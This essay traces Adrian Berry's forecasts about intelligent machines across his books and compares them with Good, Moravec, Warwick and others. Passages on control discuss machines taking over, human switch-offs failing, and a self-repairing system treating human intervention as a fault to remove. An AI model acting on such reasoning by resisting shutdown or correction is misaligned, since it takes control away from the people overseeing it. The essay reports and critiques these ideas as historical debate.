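# Adrian Berry on intelligent machines in "The Next 500 Years" (1995) and his later writing

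## Who was Adrian Berry, and what had he predicted about machines before 1995?

Adrian Berry (1937–2016) was a British science journalist who wrote popular books about the far future. He was science correspondent of the London *Daily Telegraph* from 1977 to 1996, then its consulting editor for science. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berry, Adrian*, he enthusiastically advocated space flight, and his non-fiction did more for science fiction than the two novels he wrote in the 1980s. The non-fiction is futurology, the attempt to forecast long-term social and technical change from known science and past trends. *The Next Ten Thousand Years* (1974) was a bestseller. *The Iron Sun* (1977) explored the idea that travellers might use black holes as short cuts between the stars. It is lively but, in the encyclopedia's judgement, not altogether rigorous. Berry wrote about computers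 in *The Super-Intelligent Machine* (1983), then returned to the wider future in *The Next 500 Years* (1995) and to starflight in *The Giant Leap* (1999).

Berry liked plain words. In Sciencebase's *Hand it to Adrian Berry RIP*, a younger science writer remembered him as an "infectiously enthusiastic" correspondent and described a dinner in Boston where the conversation turned to chirality, the property that lets a molecule exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. When Berry asked what chirality was, the writer said "handedness", and Berry suggested using that word instead.

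### Mechanisation in the 1974 book

Judging by reader reviews on Goodreads, *The Next Ten Thousand Years* (Berry, 1974) describes engineering projects on the scale of planets. Reviewers mention terraforming Venus and Mars (altering them so people can live there), flying cities, journeys through holes in space, and taking Jupiter apart to build a Dyson sphere, a structure around the Sun that would capture most of its light for human use.

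Berry discussed machines in the last chapter, in a passage that one of these readers copied out. He described a "long-term trend towards ever greater mechanisation". He thought that Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who around 1600 urged people to study nature by experiment in order to master it, had given this trend a new and powerful push. Berry expected the trend to continue, writing that "The Baconian scheme can be delayed, but it cannot be stopped." The passage gives no date.

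Berry argued from history. Hitler drove scientists out of Germany and announced a magical interpretation of the world, and he failed. Mao Zedong also rebelled against Bacon's philosophy, but changed his policy when he saw that he was ruining China. Berry expected every later revolt to fail too, whether the rebels were Communists, Fascists, anarchists or believers in a coming millennium. He plainly welcomed this, calling the opponents "enemies of human progress" and warning that they risked the response Japan's warlords had received at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

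This argument is rather weak. Two failed rebellions are a small sample, and Hitler's is an awkward example. His government persecuted scientists while building rockets and jet aircraft, so it rebelled against free science much more than against machines. The forecast is also very hard to refute. Berry allowed for delay and set no limit on its length, so even a society that gave up mechanisation for three centuries would count as having only delayed it.

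The passage deals with control only in the sense of refusing to build machines. Berry said that no movement could sustain such a refusal in the long run. He did not discuss there how people might direct the machines they had already built. He also did not discuss work. Mechanisation ordinarily means that machines take over tasks from human or animal muscle, but Berry did not say in that passage what the displaced workers would do, or whether the machines displacing them would be robots.

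Alex, who reviewed the book on Goodreads in 2022, wrote that its opening chapter tried to refute fears of energy and resource scarcity, and that Berry argued for a healthy space industry making vacuum tubes and cathode-ray monitors. Space would suit that industry because both devices need a vacuum inside them. But microprocessors had been on sale since 1971. If Alex's summary is fair, Berry in 1974 was proposing to make the previous generation's electronics in space, while the change that did most for machine intelligence (the ability of a computer or robot to do tasks that need thought when a person does them) was the move to smaller and cheaper circuits.

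Alex also thought that Berry had never made a positive case for the limitless growth he needed. He had proposed fusion and plastics as the remedy for a world without oil or metal, and Alex pointed out that plastics come largely from oil. Another reviewer objected that Berry's algae could hardly transform Venus, because photosynthesis needs water. Although these complaints concern energy and planets, they are a reason for caution about Berry's method, which seems to have been to choose an outcome and assume that the steps towards it would be found.

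None of the six Goodreads reviews mentions a thinking machine. This is weak evidence that the book doesn't discuss them, because it has more than two hundred pages and most of the reviews are a paragraph or two long. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is consistent with this, describing the topics of Berry's 1970s books as mostly physics and speculative technology. One reader wrote that Berry had "no problem contemplating the end of human life", but did not suggest that machines would cause it or inherit what was left.

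### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

By 1974 a much bolder forecast about machines had been in print for nine years. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes at Bletchley Park alongside Alan Turing, the mathematician whose work underlies the theory of computing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a sufficiently clever machine would set off a runaway improvement in machines. The argument is short:

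1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Since it designs better than they do, it could design a machine better than itself. (Good left this step unstated.)
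5. The new machine could repeat the process, and so could its successor. This is the "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument relies mostly on its definition. Anyone who grants that such a machine exists has already granted that it outdoes the best human engineers, and the third step follows immediately. But the improvements may not stay large. Suppose the second machine is better than the first by ten units on some scale of ability, the third better than the second by five, the fourth better than the third by two and a half, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, yet the total gain never reaches twenty units. For an explosion, each generation has to find the next improvement quickly, and about as easily as the last, or more easily. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises only make it a serious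 possibility.

Good held that the designers of the first machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of brain cells form assemblies, using it to explain how a brain, and so perhaps a machine, could embody meaning and memory. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traced Good's interest in the brain to artificial neural networks, programs that imitate connected brain cells and learn by strengthening the links between cells that are active together. In 1960 IBM asked Good to evaluate an early one, the Perceptron, and he came to think that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine.

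Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built but also saw a danger in it. Barrat noted that people who quote the paper usually leave out two of its statements. One is its opening sentence, in which Good wrote that humanity will survive only if people build an ultraintelligent machine soon. The other is the condition Good attached to his claim that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, which is that it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". On Barrat's reading, Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. But a machine that is not already docile has no evident reason to give honest advice about this. Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

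Good defined his machine by what it can do, so the five steps of his argument do not depend on whether it has experiences. A writer could accept the whole argument and still deny that the machine was conscious.

### Did Berry use it?

Berry, in his 1974 passage, and Good, in his paper, were both confident about machines, but for different reasons. Good thought people needed an ultraintelligent machine to survive, while Berry thought mechanisation would advance whether people wanted it or not, because its enemies had failed. Berry doesn't mention machines improving other machines in the passage, an idea central to Good's argument. On this evidence, he did not draw on Good there, but whether he did elsewhere in the book is undetermined.

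*The Super-Intelligent Machine* is the more likely place. Jonathan Cape published the 182-page book in London in 1983, nine years after Berry's book about planets. Its subtitle is *An Electronic Odyssey*, and its title is close to Good's phrase. Open Library lists it under two Dewey numbers, 001.64 and 001.535, which librarians at the time used for data processing and artificial intelligence.

The record for *The Super-Intelligent Machine* has no description or reader reviews, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the title without comment. The title alone is poor evidence of a forecast. It could refer to something Berry expected within decades or in the remote future, or it could be a publisher's embellishment for a history of the computer. These sources therefore don't establish what Berry thought in 1983 about whether machines would surpass people, how soon and by what route, whether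 they could be conscious, whether people could keep control of them, or how robots would affect employment.

It would be easy to check whether Berry drew on Good's work. The book has an index and a bibliography on pages 167 to 171, and the catalogue entry for *The Next Ten Thousand Years* lists a bibliography on pages 199 to 205. An entry for Good in either book would show that Berry knew of his work, though not that he agreed with it.

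If Berry did come to accept Good's argument and still held his 1974 view, the two together imply that nobody could permanently prevent the building of an ultraintelligent machine, and that people's safety would then depend on its docility. His cheerfulness about mechanisation in 1974 doesn't tell us how he would have felt about that, because in that passage he was thinking about people who opposed technology, not about the possibility that machines might be a threat.

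### The baseline forecasts

These are the predictions from before 1995 that bear on machines. All four come from the 1974 book.

1. Mechanisation will go on increasing. Berry gave no date, reasoned from a long historical trend, and welcomed it. This rests on his own text, as a Goodreads reader quoted it.
2. Political and religious movements can delay mechanisation but cannot stop it. Again there is no date. His reason was the failure of Hitler's and Mao's revolts against Bacon's philosophy, and he approved of the outcome. This also rests on his own text, from the same quotation.
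3. Factories in space will make electronic parts, among them vacuum tubes and cathode-ray monitors. This rests on one reviewer's report, which includes neither a date nor Berry's reason.
4. People will remake planets and take Jupiter apart for materials. This rests on several reviewers' reports. It bears on machines only indirectly, since the reviewers do not say whether human crews or robots would do the work.

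## What does "The Next 500 Years" say about intelligent machines and robots?

Berry's 1974 passage on mechanisation did not include thinking machines. In *The Next 500 Years* (1995), according to the publisher's description of the Headline paperback, he foresaw a new generation of "super-intelligent robots that may replace human beings". He also foresaw people storing human personalities on computer disks, for retrieval after death.

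The publisher wrote this description, and its wording may be more dramatic than Berry's own. It gives no date for either forecast and no explanation of how engineers would bring it about. It also mentions no safeguards, and only the word "replace" hints at danger.

### The book and its readers

According to a description of the 1996 American edition of "The Next 500 Years", Berry draws on current research to try to imagine the next five centuries, much as Galileo or Jules Verne might have tried to imagine the late twentieth century.

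The main text ends on page 239 of the first edition's 338 pages. Berry followed it with 39 pages of appendices, a glossary, 26 pages of references and notes, a bibliography and an index. This is a lot for a popular book and suggests he wanted readers to be able to check his claims.

Probably only a minority of those 239 pages concern machines, though the exact number is undetermined. Only two of the six forecasts the publisher lists are about machine intelligence. The others are about farming the seas, another Ice Age, settling the Moon and Mars and mining asteroids, and building very fast starships. Berry also covered transport, food and military developments. The jacket painting shows a city on Mars, and a library supplier lists the 1996 paperback under Dewey 500.5, the number for space sciences. Librarians had put his 1983 book under computing.

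A reviewer at Doug's Library, who was looking for books to teach in a freshman seminar in autumn 1996, thought Berry made some interesting predictions and tried to justify them from recent history. But the reviewer complained that Berry too often put in a "big, sour dose of politics", and concluded that there must be better books on the future.

The reviewer doesn't identify the politics. In 1974, though, Berry had argued that mechanisation was unstoppable because Hitler and Mao had failed to stop it. If he reasoned the same way in 1995, some of the politics that annoyed the reviewer may have been part of his evidence.

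The paperback carries warmer praise. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke "very much enjoyed" the book, and the lyricist Tim Rice called Berry as perceptive as Clarke. The seminar teacher's opinion is probably worth more, because publishers choose such lines to sell books. Neither the teacher nor the two men quoted on the paperback mention robots.

The book stayed in circulation for twenty years. W. H. Freeman's 1996 New York edition has the same number of pages as the London one, so the text is probably the same. Gramercy Books reissued it in 1999, and Book Guild published an ebook in 2015, the year before Berry died. It is unclear whether he revised the text for the ebook. Amazon lists the ebook at 257 pages, but this doesn't settle the question because ebook page counts vary with how they are measured.

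### What "replace" might mean

Robots could replace people at work, leaving them with nothing to do but enjoy themselves, or replace them altogether as the planet's dominant species. The forecast about stored personalities raises a third possibility, that people would move into machines themselves. The description fits all three, and the word "may" makes the forecast nearly impossible to refute.

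The book's only deadline for intelligent robots is the one in its title, around the year 2495. Readers need a more precise date because it affects everything else in the book. If the robots arrive in 2050, the settling of Mars and the farming of the seas would mostly happen in a world with minds better than ours, and a forecaster could no longer use human history to predict how those projects would go. Prediction would be even harder if Good was right about an intelligence explosion. If the robots arrive in 2450, most of the other developments Berry forecasts could happen without them.

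### Berry's argument from chess

Berry had explained why he expected machines to think in a letter to the *Spectator* seven years before the book. *Cobbling up thought* (Berry, 1988) was a reply to a reader, Matthew Huntbach, who had called the prospects for teaching machines to think a "load of cobblers". Berry listed games at which machines had beaten people. In 1961 A. L. Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that consistently beat him. A computer had since defeated the world backgammon champion, and by 1988 machines could routinely beat every chess player below the rank of grandmaster.

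Berry thought that playing chess well required genuine thinking, because programmers in effect gave the machine only the rules and the object of the game, and the machine created its own method of winning. He quoted Hans Berliner, who wrote the backgammon program, as saying that a machine that mastered chess "could soon be adapted into one which could manage much of human affairs".

Progress here comes from better programs and is measured by board games. Berry didn't mention faster hardware or market demand. He also named no danger, although other writers would soon be worrying about machines that manage much of human affairs. He seems to have quoted Berliner simply because the quotation was a good answer to Huntbach.

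The chess part of this prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But nobody adapted Deep Blue to manage human affairs, and IBM retired it.

Berry was also wrong about how chess programs worked. The programmers of 1988 supplied much more than the rules. They also wrote the procedure for searching through possible moves and usually the formula for scoring the resulting positions. His description does fit AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, but that program did not appear until 2017.

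The letter also contains a smaller slip. Berry wrote that three scientists had "recently" said in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* that a machine able to beat grandmasters would have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon published a nearly identical sentence in that journal in 1958. If he meant that sentence, he was presenting a thirty-year-old claim as recent.

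Computers in 2026 do a good deal of office work, so Berliner's conclusion looks more plausible than it did in 1997. But the systems that do this work learned mainly from huge amounts of human writing, and are based very little on programs like those Berry described.

### Personalities on computer disks

The second forecast is easier to test with arithmetic if we assume that a personality lies in the pattern of connections between brain cells. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so a record of them at one byte each would fill 100 terabytes. A typical home computer in 1995 had a disk of about one gigabyte, so the record would have needed 100,000 such disks. In 2026 it would need three or four of the largest ones. Anyone in 1995 who extended the trend in disk capacity could reasonably have concluded that storage would not be the obstacle for long.

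The difficulty is in reading the brain. In 2024 biologists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. They had to slice up the brain to map it. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly 600,000 times as many. Even with a complete wiring diagram, someone would have to know how each connection behaves before a computer could run it as a working mind.

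"Retrieval" is also vague. It could mean a program that imitates a dead relative's letters, which people can already make. If Berry meant that the dead person would wake up and go on living, nobody is close to doing that, and no improvement in data storage can settle whether a copy would be the same person. The forecast has not failed, because it sets no date before 2495.

### Moravec's timetable

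Other people were giving dates, and two years before Berry's book came out, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out an unusually detailed timetable in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than any other large circuit in the human nervous system. He compared it with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to do a retina's job. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave him ten trillion a second, or the work of ten thousand average supercomputers of the time.

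He then observed that machine calculation had improved about a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate a ten-thousandfold improvement takes about 27 years, so an average supercomputer would match the brain in around 2020. Moravec said "less than fifty years", which left room for error. If the trend lasted, underestimating the brain by a factor of a thousand would add only another twenty years.

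Moravec predicted four generations of "universal robots", his name for general-purpose robots. He measured the speed of their computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Generation | Period | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | Moving about and handling everyday objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
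| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate | Simulating the world around it |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | Human | Reasoning |

Moravec explained the differences with a robot at work in a kitchen. A first-generation robot fails if one corner is too cramped for a step in its program, and its owner has to rearrange the kitchen or get new software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and probably finds a way round the problem. A third-generation robot practises the task in simulation first, so it is likely to succeed at the first real attempt. A fourth-generation robot can take a general instruction such as "earn a living" and write its own program to do it.

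The last row looks odd because computing power only triples, whereas each earlier step multiplies it by about thirty, as a thousandfold rise in twenty years implies. At Moravec's rate, the fourth generation should have had about 30 million MIPS.

The hardware forecast came true decades early. By about 2017, a single graphics card sold for computer games could perform ten trillion operations a second. The robot forecasts have been much less accurate. In the first decade of the century, households got robot vacuum cleaners, which do one job, rather than the general-purpose machines that Moravec had expected in factories, offices and eventually homes. He thought second-generation robots might become the largest industry on earth, but in 2026 they are nowhere near it.

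He also expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, with machines acquiring animal skills a few at a time and learning to reason about the everyday world last. Instead, computers learned to converse and reason fluently about everyday matters while robots still struggled with housework. Moravec had seen part of the explanation. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, he wrote, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine to move the pieces. He concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, and that people find reasoning hard only because evolution has had so little time to make them good at it.

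This is a serious problem for Berry's 1988 argument. If chess is hard for people mainly because their brains are badly organised for it, mastering chess shows very little about what else a machine can do. Moravec made the point in 1993, before Berry wrote his book, according to the Doug's Library reviewer's dating. It is unclear whether Berry had absorbed it by then.

Berry's super-intelligent robots sound much like those Moravec predicted in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, published the same year as Berry's book. Moravec expected robots to surpass humanity "in mind and body" in about fifty years. The description doesn't suggest that Berry accepted that timescale or relied on the growth of computing power. The nine-page bibliography would show whether he had at least read Moravec.

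### Could people keep control?

Moravec believed that people could build obedience into the machines. In a 1995 *Wired* interview with Charles Platt, archived in Elon University's predictions database, he said that robots programmed to obey corporate laws would be doing all the work by 2040. Platt asked whether the robots would look for loopholes, as businesses do. Moravec replied that law-abiding robot companies would have to suppress rogue ones, and that other built-in laws would break up any company that grew dangerously large. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how people wrote the laws, and that if they did it well, they would live like slave owners whose servants never complain, at least for a while.

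Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University, was less cheerful. *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995) reports his talk to the British Association, which promotes science to the public. Warwick expected a computer to match some human thinking abilities within fifty years. He said machines would then learn to copy themselves and eventually surpass most people intellectually, and could begin to take over the planet by the end of the twenty-first century. He pointed out that people do not treat less intelligent animals kindly, and said we could not count on intelligent robots to treat us any better.

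Warwick's fifty-year forecast was too cautious. Some computers already matched some human thinking abilities in 1995, as he acknowledged when he brought up chess. If the forecast is read more strictly, to mean that a machine would match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, it still came true well before 2045. The comparison with animals is weaker, because people keep animals for food and labour, and a machine would need its own reason to treat people badly. But Warwick claimed only that nobody could rely on a machine's kindness, and that seems right.

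Warwick soon became bolder. In 1995 he had called a new form of life "possible". In March 1997 he told readers of *Times Higher Education* to be ready for "a life of slavery", in which machines would control human farms and perhaps human pets.

A lively dispute about control took place in the *Spectator*, which had printed Berry's letter. In October 1994 the magazine published "Not with a bang but a bleep", an article by Warwick Collins about the threat from artificial intelligence. Cahn (1994), writing from Cambridge, replied that human operators have fingers and can switch computers off, and that computers may design microcircuits but cannot make them, because they cannot deposit metal strips, cut metal or mould plastics. Derek Partridge, a professor of computer science at Exeter with 25 years in the field, wrote in *Switching off* (1994) that the field's history was one of failed predictions,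 and mockingly proposed that the real menace was vacuum cleaners conspiring through the National Grid.

Cahn's second point was out of date when he made it, because factories had been cutting metal with computer-controlled machine tools for decades. Computers could not run the whole chain from raw material to finished computer without human help, and they still can't. But this limit depends on how far automation has gone, so it gives no permanent protection.

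Collins (1994), in *Digit dig*, ridiculed the idea that one man's finger could turn off a huge network that controlled power stations and hospitals. Prospect's *Lock up your laptops* argues the point more fully. Collins almost certainly wrote it too, since its writer recalls raising the subject in the *Spectator* and being told to switch the system off. The article invites readers to try switching off the internet. It argues that a switch is a physical thing that somebody has to design and install before it is needed, so people must first agree that there is a danger and decide whom to trust with the power to cut everyone off.

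The *Prospect* essay also explains why a machine might resist. If engineers instruct a computer system to repair itself, it will fix broken parts and look for anything that might cause a fault later, including people who can interfere with it. An innocent instruction could therefore have the same effect as a drive for self-defence, even if the system were not conscious and hated nobody. The weak step is the assumption that the machine would classify human intervention as a fault. Engineers could try to make it treat intervention as normal, though they would have to think of this in time and get it right.

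Collins expected computers to control the factories that make other computers within forty years, which means by the later 2030s. He blamed the stock market crash of 1987 on interconnected computers that sold shares in a spiral nobody had predicted, and said that only a human decision to shut the markets prevented further damage. If so, the example supports the other side of the argument, because people were able to stop the computers.

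Judging by Berry's description, he agreed with Moravec, Warwick and Collins on one point, that machines might replace people. It is unclear whether he found this frightening, as Warwick and Collins did, or tolerable, as Moravec did. It is also unclear what he thought of Cahn's switch. But a switch protects people only if they are willing to leave the machines off, and in 1974 Berry did not believe any society could do that permanently.

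## What part do computers and robots play in "The Giant Leap" and Berry's later journalism?

Four years after he forecast super-intelligent robots, Berry published a book about sending people to the stars. According to the blurb in World of Books' *The Giant Leap*, he expected people to leave the solar system within two centuries, or by about 2200, and to found colonies. Their ships would be fast enough to arrive "well within a human lifetime".

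Reviewers of "The Giant Leap" wrote a lot about the engines, the food and the politics, but very little about computers or robots. Roland Green, in the American library magazine *Booklist*, listed "computers" among the topics on which Berry was eloquent, but didn't say what Berry claimed about them. Neither Green nor any of four other reviewers mentioned a robot, a robotic probe or a thinking machine, though three of them mentioned computer games. If Berry had argued at length that machines would surpass people, one of those three would probably have mentioned it. But the reviews are short, and it remains unclear what he wrote about ship's computers and robotic probes.

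### Computers against the state

The clearest role Berry gave computers in *The Giant Leap* was political, and it appears in his third chapter, "The Twilight of the State". According to one reviewer, who liked the book's science but disliked this chapter, it argues that the internet and encryption will end government and taxes, which are holding private enterprise back from a profitable and inevitable future in space. Presumably the idea is that people who can encrypt their messages can also hide their money, so entrepreneurs will have more to spend on spaceships. Berry thought the shift in power had already begun: "Government is rapidly weakening while the power of private entrepreneurs is growing stronger."

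Berry seems to have thought that the internet would weaken governments as printing had weakened the Church. BookPage (2001) reported that he opened with Giordano Bruno, the philosopher whom the Inquisition burned in 1600 after he speculated that other stars had planets. Berry then discussed how printing loosened religion's grip on Europe and how governments were trying to police the internet.

A trend that is a few years old is weak evidence about the next two hundred years. The reviewer who disliked chapter three advised Berry to talk to disillusioned Marxists, who had also once believed their future was inevitable. In 2000 the governments of rich countries took about a third of national income in tax, and they still do.

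Berry's faith in private companies has proved better founded. The critic Roz Kaveney complained that he believed, "thus far against the evidence", that private enterprise would take people to the planets and beyond. SpaceX now launches most of the world's satellites, but it has not taken anyone to another planet, and a NASA contract saved it from bankruptcy in 2008.

Berry also suggested that travellers could pay their fare by investing money before they left, so that compound interest would cover the cost by the time they returned. This relies on time dilation, the slowing of clocks aboard a ship moving close to the speed of light. On a round trip to a star 25 light-years away, at 99% of the speed of light, about fifty years pass on Earth but only seven on the ship. Money earning 3% a year grows more than fourfold in those fifty years. But the shipbuilders will want their money before departure,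 and colonists don't come back to collect the interest. The scheme does give people a selfish reason to travel, which a robot would neither have nor need.

### Computer games for the crew

Kirkus Reviews (2001) listed three of Berry's engines. An antimatter drive would get its energy from matter and antimatter destroying each other. A Bussard ramjet would scoop up the thin hydrogen between the stars to fuel a fusion reactor, and a light sail would use a beam of light to push the ship.

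Passengers cause most of the other problems the *Kirkus* reviewer described. They need shielding from radiation, room to exercise so that they don't arrive too weak to start a colony, and years of food. Berry proposed supplying the food by recycling on an enormous scale, making meals from any organic material, even used tyres. He thought most passengers might spend the voyage in suspended animation, perhaps at very low temperatures, while elaborate computer games helped the waking crew cope with loneliness.

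Kaveney doubted that games would keep people happy in "infinite silent space", and some evidence supports her. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, and most developed trouble with sleep or alertness. A crew travelling at half the speed of light would spend more than seven years getting to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun.

It isn't obvious why anyone on the ship should be awake. Someone or something on board has to make the decisions, because a message from Proxima takes more than four years to reach Earth and the reply takes another four. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent plan activities for its Deep Space 1 probe and respond to simulated faults by itself. A much better program might look after a ship full of sleepers, and then nobody would need the games. Berry may have thought that no machine would be good enough by 2200,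 or that passengers wouldn't trust one. He may also not have connected this book with his 1995 predictions about robots.

### Why send people?

Every craft people have sent out of the solar system so far is a robot. The farthest, Voyager 1, left Earth in 1977 and is now about one light-day away. Proxima is more than 1,500 times as far.

Robot ships need far less energy than ships carrying people because they can be much lighter. Getting a 1,000-tonne crewed ship, a little over twice the weight of the International Space Station, to half the speed of light would take at least as much energy as the whole world now uses in 23 years, even with a perfect engine, and the ship would also have to brake at the other end. A ten-tonne robot ship would need about twelve weeks' worth to reach the same speed. The *Kirkus* reviewer remarked that even the shortest interstellar voyage "could bankrupt most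 nations", and most of that cost would come from carrying people.

The passengers are also the reason the ship must travel so fast. A machine that can switch itself off does not need to arrive within a human lifetime. At 1% of the speed of light, it would take over four centuries to reach Proxima but would need about three thousand times less energy per kilogram than at half the speed of light. Suspended animation would give people the same advantage, if anyone could make it work reliably for centuries.

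Berry's reason for sending people, if he gave one, was probably in a chapter that Green mentioned, "The Migratory Imperative". The blurb describes voyages of colonisation, and Kaveney took the book's central idea to be that humanity would settle distant planets and survive into the last cold ages of the universe. Settlement is a serious reason to send people, because a robot can find out what another planet is like, but a cheap ship with nobody on it is useless to people who want to live there.

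But wanting to settle a planet does not justify sending people there before robots. A robot travelling at half the speed of light could reach Proxima and send back a report within about thirteen years of launch. That is a short delay in a two-century plan, and it would be reckless to send colonists to an unexamined planet. In an essay on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) proposes a similar compromise, in which robots and artificial intelligence go first into any new territory and perhaps help people to follow.

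Keith Wiley, a computing specialist at the University of Washington, was less hopeful that people would travel to the stars themselves. According to Centauri Dreams (2011), he expected two technologies to arrive before the others that starflight needs: artificial general intelligence (a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind) and mind uploading (the transfer of a person's mind to a computer). He thought people would then send machines in their place.

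Berry had forecast something close to both in 1995, when he wrote of super-intelligent robots and of personalities stored on computer disks. These forecasts are consistent with his belief in crewed starships if the starships come first. His dates allow that, since he expected colonists to leave by about 2200 and the robots to exist by about 2495. If the robots come first, crewed ships are hard to justify on his own economic reasoning, because a company seeking profit would not carry people it didn't need unless they paid for their tickets. Crewed ships would then survive as a passenger business for people who wanted to emigrate. That could be enough to keep them flying, but on a much smaller scale than the destiny of the species implies.

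### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, Casti (1999) reviewed two well-known new books for *Nature* that February. One was *Robot* by Moravec, whose 1993 timetable Berry could have known, and the other was *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. By Casti's account, Moravec and Kurzweil both expected machines to displace people as the leading intellects on Earth around the middle of the twenty-first century, about 150 years before Berry's deadline for the first colonists.

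Kurzweil relied on what he called the law of accelerating returns, arguing that computer technology builds on its own progress, so each advance takes less time than the one before. Casti gave the example that computers took 90 years to reach their first million instructions per second, but by 1999 they gained another million in a day. When engineers could no longer shrink the circuits on a chip, Kurzweil expected them to stack circuits in three dimensions and later to compute with DNA or quantum effects. He predicted that computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing power within twenty years. He also predicted that well before 2050 computers would be conscious and people would be merging with them through brain implants.

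Casti wrote that all the available evidence supported this law "completely", which was too generous. The evidence showed that calculation was getting faster and cheaper. Getting from there to a machine that thinks requires a separate argument, and getting to one that is conscious requires another.

Moravec's contribution bears more directly on starflight. He thought of intelligent machines as "children of our minds" that would learn people's skills and share their values, and he said people should want these heirs to outdo them. Anyone who accepts this can easily reply to Berry that a ship full of robots would carry humanity's descendants, so the robots could do the migrating. This reply fails if the machines don't share human values, and it doesn't satisfy would-be emigrants who want to see the new planet in person.

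It is unclear whether Berry responded to Moravec or Kurzweil. He had time to do so when he revised the book for a London paperback in 2000, and, according to Author Wars' *The Giant Leap*, the first American edition followed in September 2001. The American paperback has thirty pages of notes and a ten-page bibliography, so he had room to cite them. None of the five reviewers mentioned either writer.

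### Probes that copy themselves

A robot that could build copies of itself would strengthen the case for machines. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle do this. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts how the physicist Frank Tipler applied the idea to interstellar exploration. In his scheme, a civilisation sends out a few probes, each one builds more at the star it reaches, and the copies travel on.

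If each hop covered ten light-years and took 500 years, including building time, the probes would cross the galaxy in about five million years, less than a two-thousandth of its age. Tipler used this to argue that if other civilisations existed, their probes should already be here. The probes would appeal to someone planning a voyage because the owner pays only for the first launch, after which the probes build more from local rock and metal.

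Nobody can build such a probe yet, because machines still need human help to turn raw ore into a computer. But crewed starships are no closer to being built, and Berry's forecast allowed two hundred years.

### Berry's journalism from 1996

Three years before *The Giant Leap*, Berry included a piece called "Get Resurrected with Frank Tipler" in *Galileo and the Dolphins* (1996), a collection of several dozen short pieces on science. The title must refer to Tipler's theory, set out in a 1994 book, that computers in the far future will bring everyone who ever lived back to life as simulations. Berry was probably making fun of the theory, since he put the piece in a part of the book called "Strange Beliefs", close to one called "The Paranormal is all Peter Pan". Making fun of it need not contradict his own forecast about personalities on disks, because his disks would hold a record made while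 the person was alive, whereas Tipler's computers would have to reconstruct people who left no record.

Several other titles are about computers or sound as if they are. "10 GOTO 10" is a line of code that makes a computer repeat itself forever. "Reaper and Creeper" matches the names of two programs from the early 1970s. Creeper moved from computer to computer across a network, and Reaper found and deleted it. "I'll Be Back!" is the catchphrase of the robot assassin in the *Terminator* films, and the piece comes directly after "Cars without Drivers". "The Day the Computer Murdered the Magnate" is the only menacing title, and at five pages it is the longest piece in its part of the book.

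It is unclear what Berry claimed in these pieces, and their headlines are a poor guide to his arguments. All except "10 GOTO 10" come under the heading "Tools for the Next Millennium", so he may have thought of computers in 1996 mainly as useful equipment. If he was predicting driverless cars, he was right, because they have carried paying passengers in Phoenix since 2020. Booksellers' descriptions of the collection did not give these pieces prominence. A synopsis of the 1997 American edition, in Awesome Books' *Galileo & the Dolphins*, lists seven sciences, from archaeology to zoology, but not computing.

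Deep Blue won its six-game match against Kasparov on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). This was an obvious subject for a column, and Berry could have claimed that the result bore out his 1988 letter, but no comment of his on the match has come to light.

No dated remark by Berry on thinking machines or robots has been found in the *Telegraph* or the magazine *Astronomy Now* between then and his death in 2016. A *Sunday Telegraph* column from February 2015 was about the night sky and, against the scientific consensus, attributed climate change to violent events in the galaxy instead of carbon dioxide. The 1988 letter is still the latest text in which Berry plainly says, in his own words, that machines can think.
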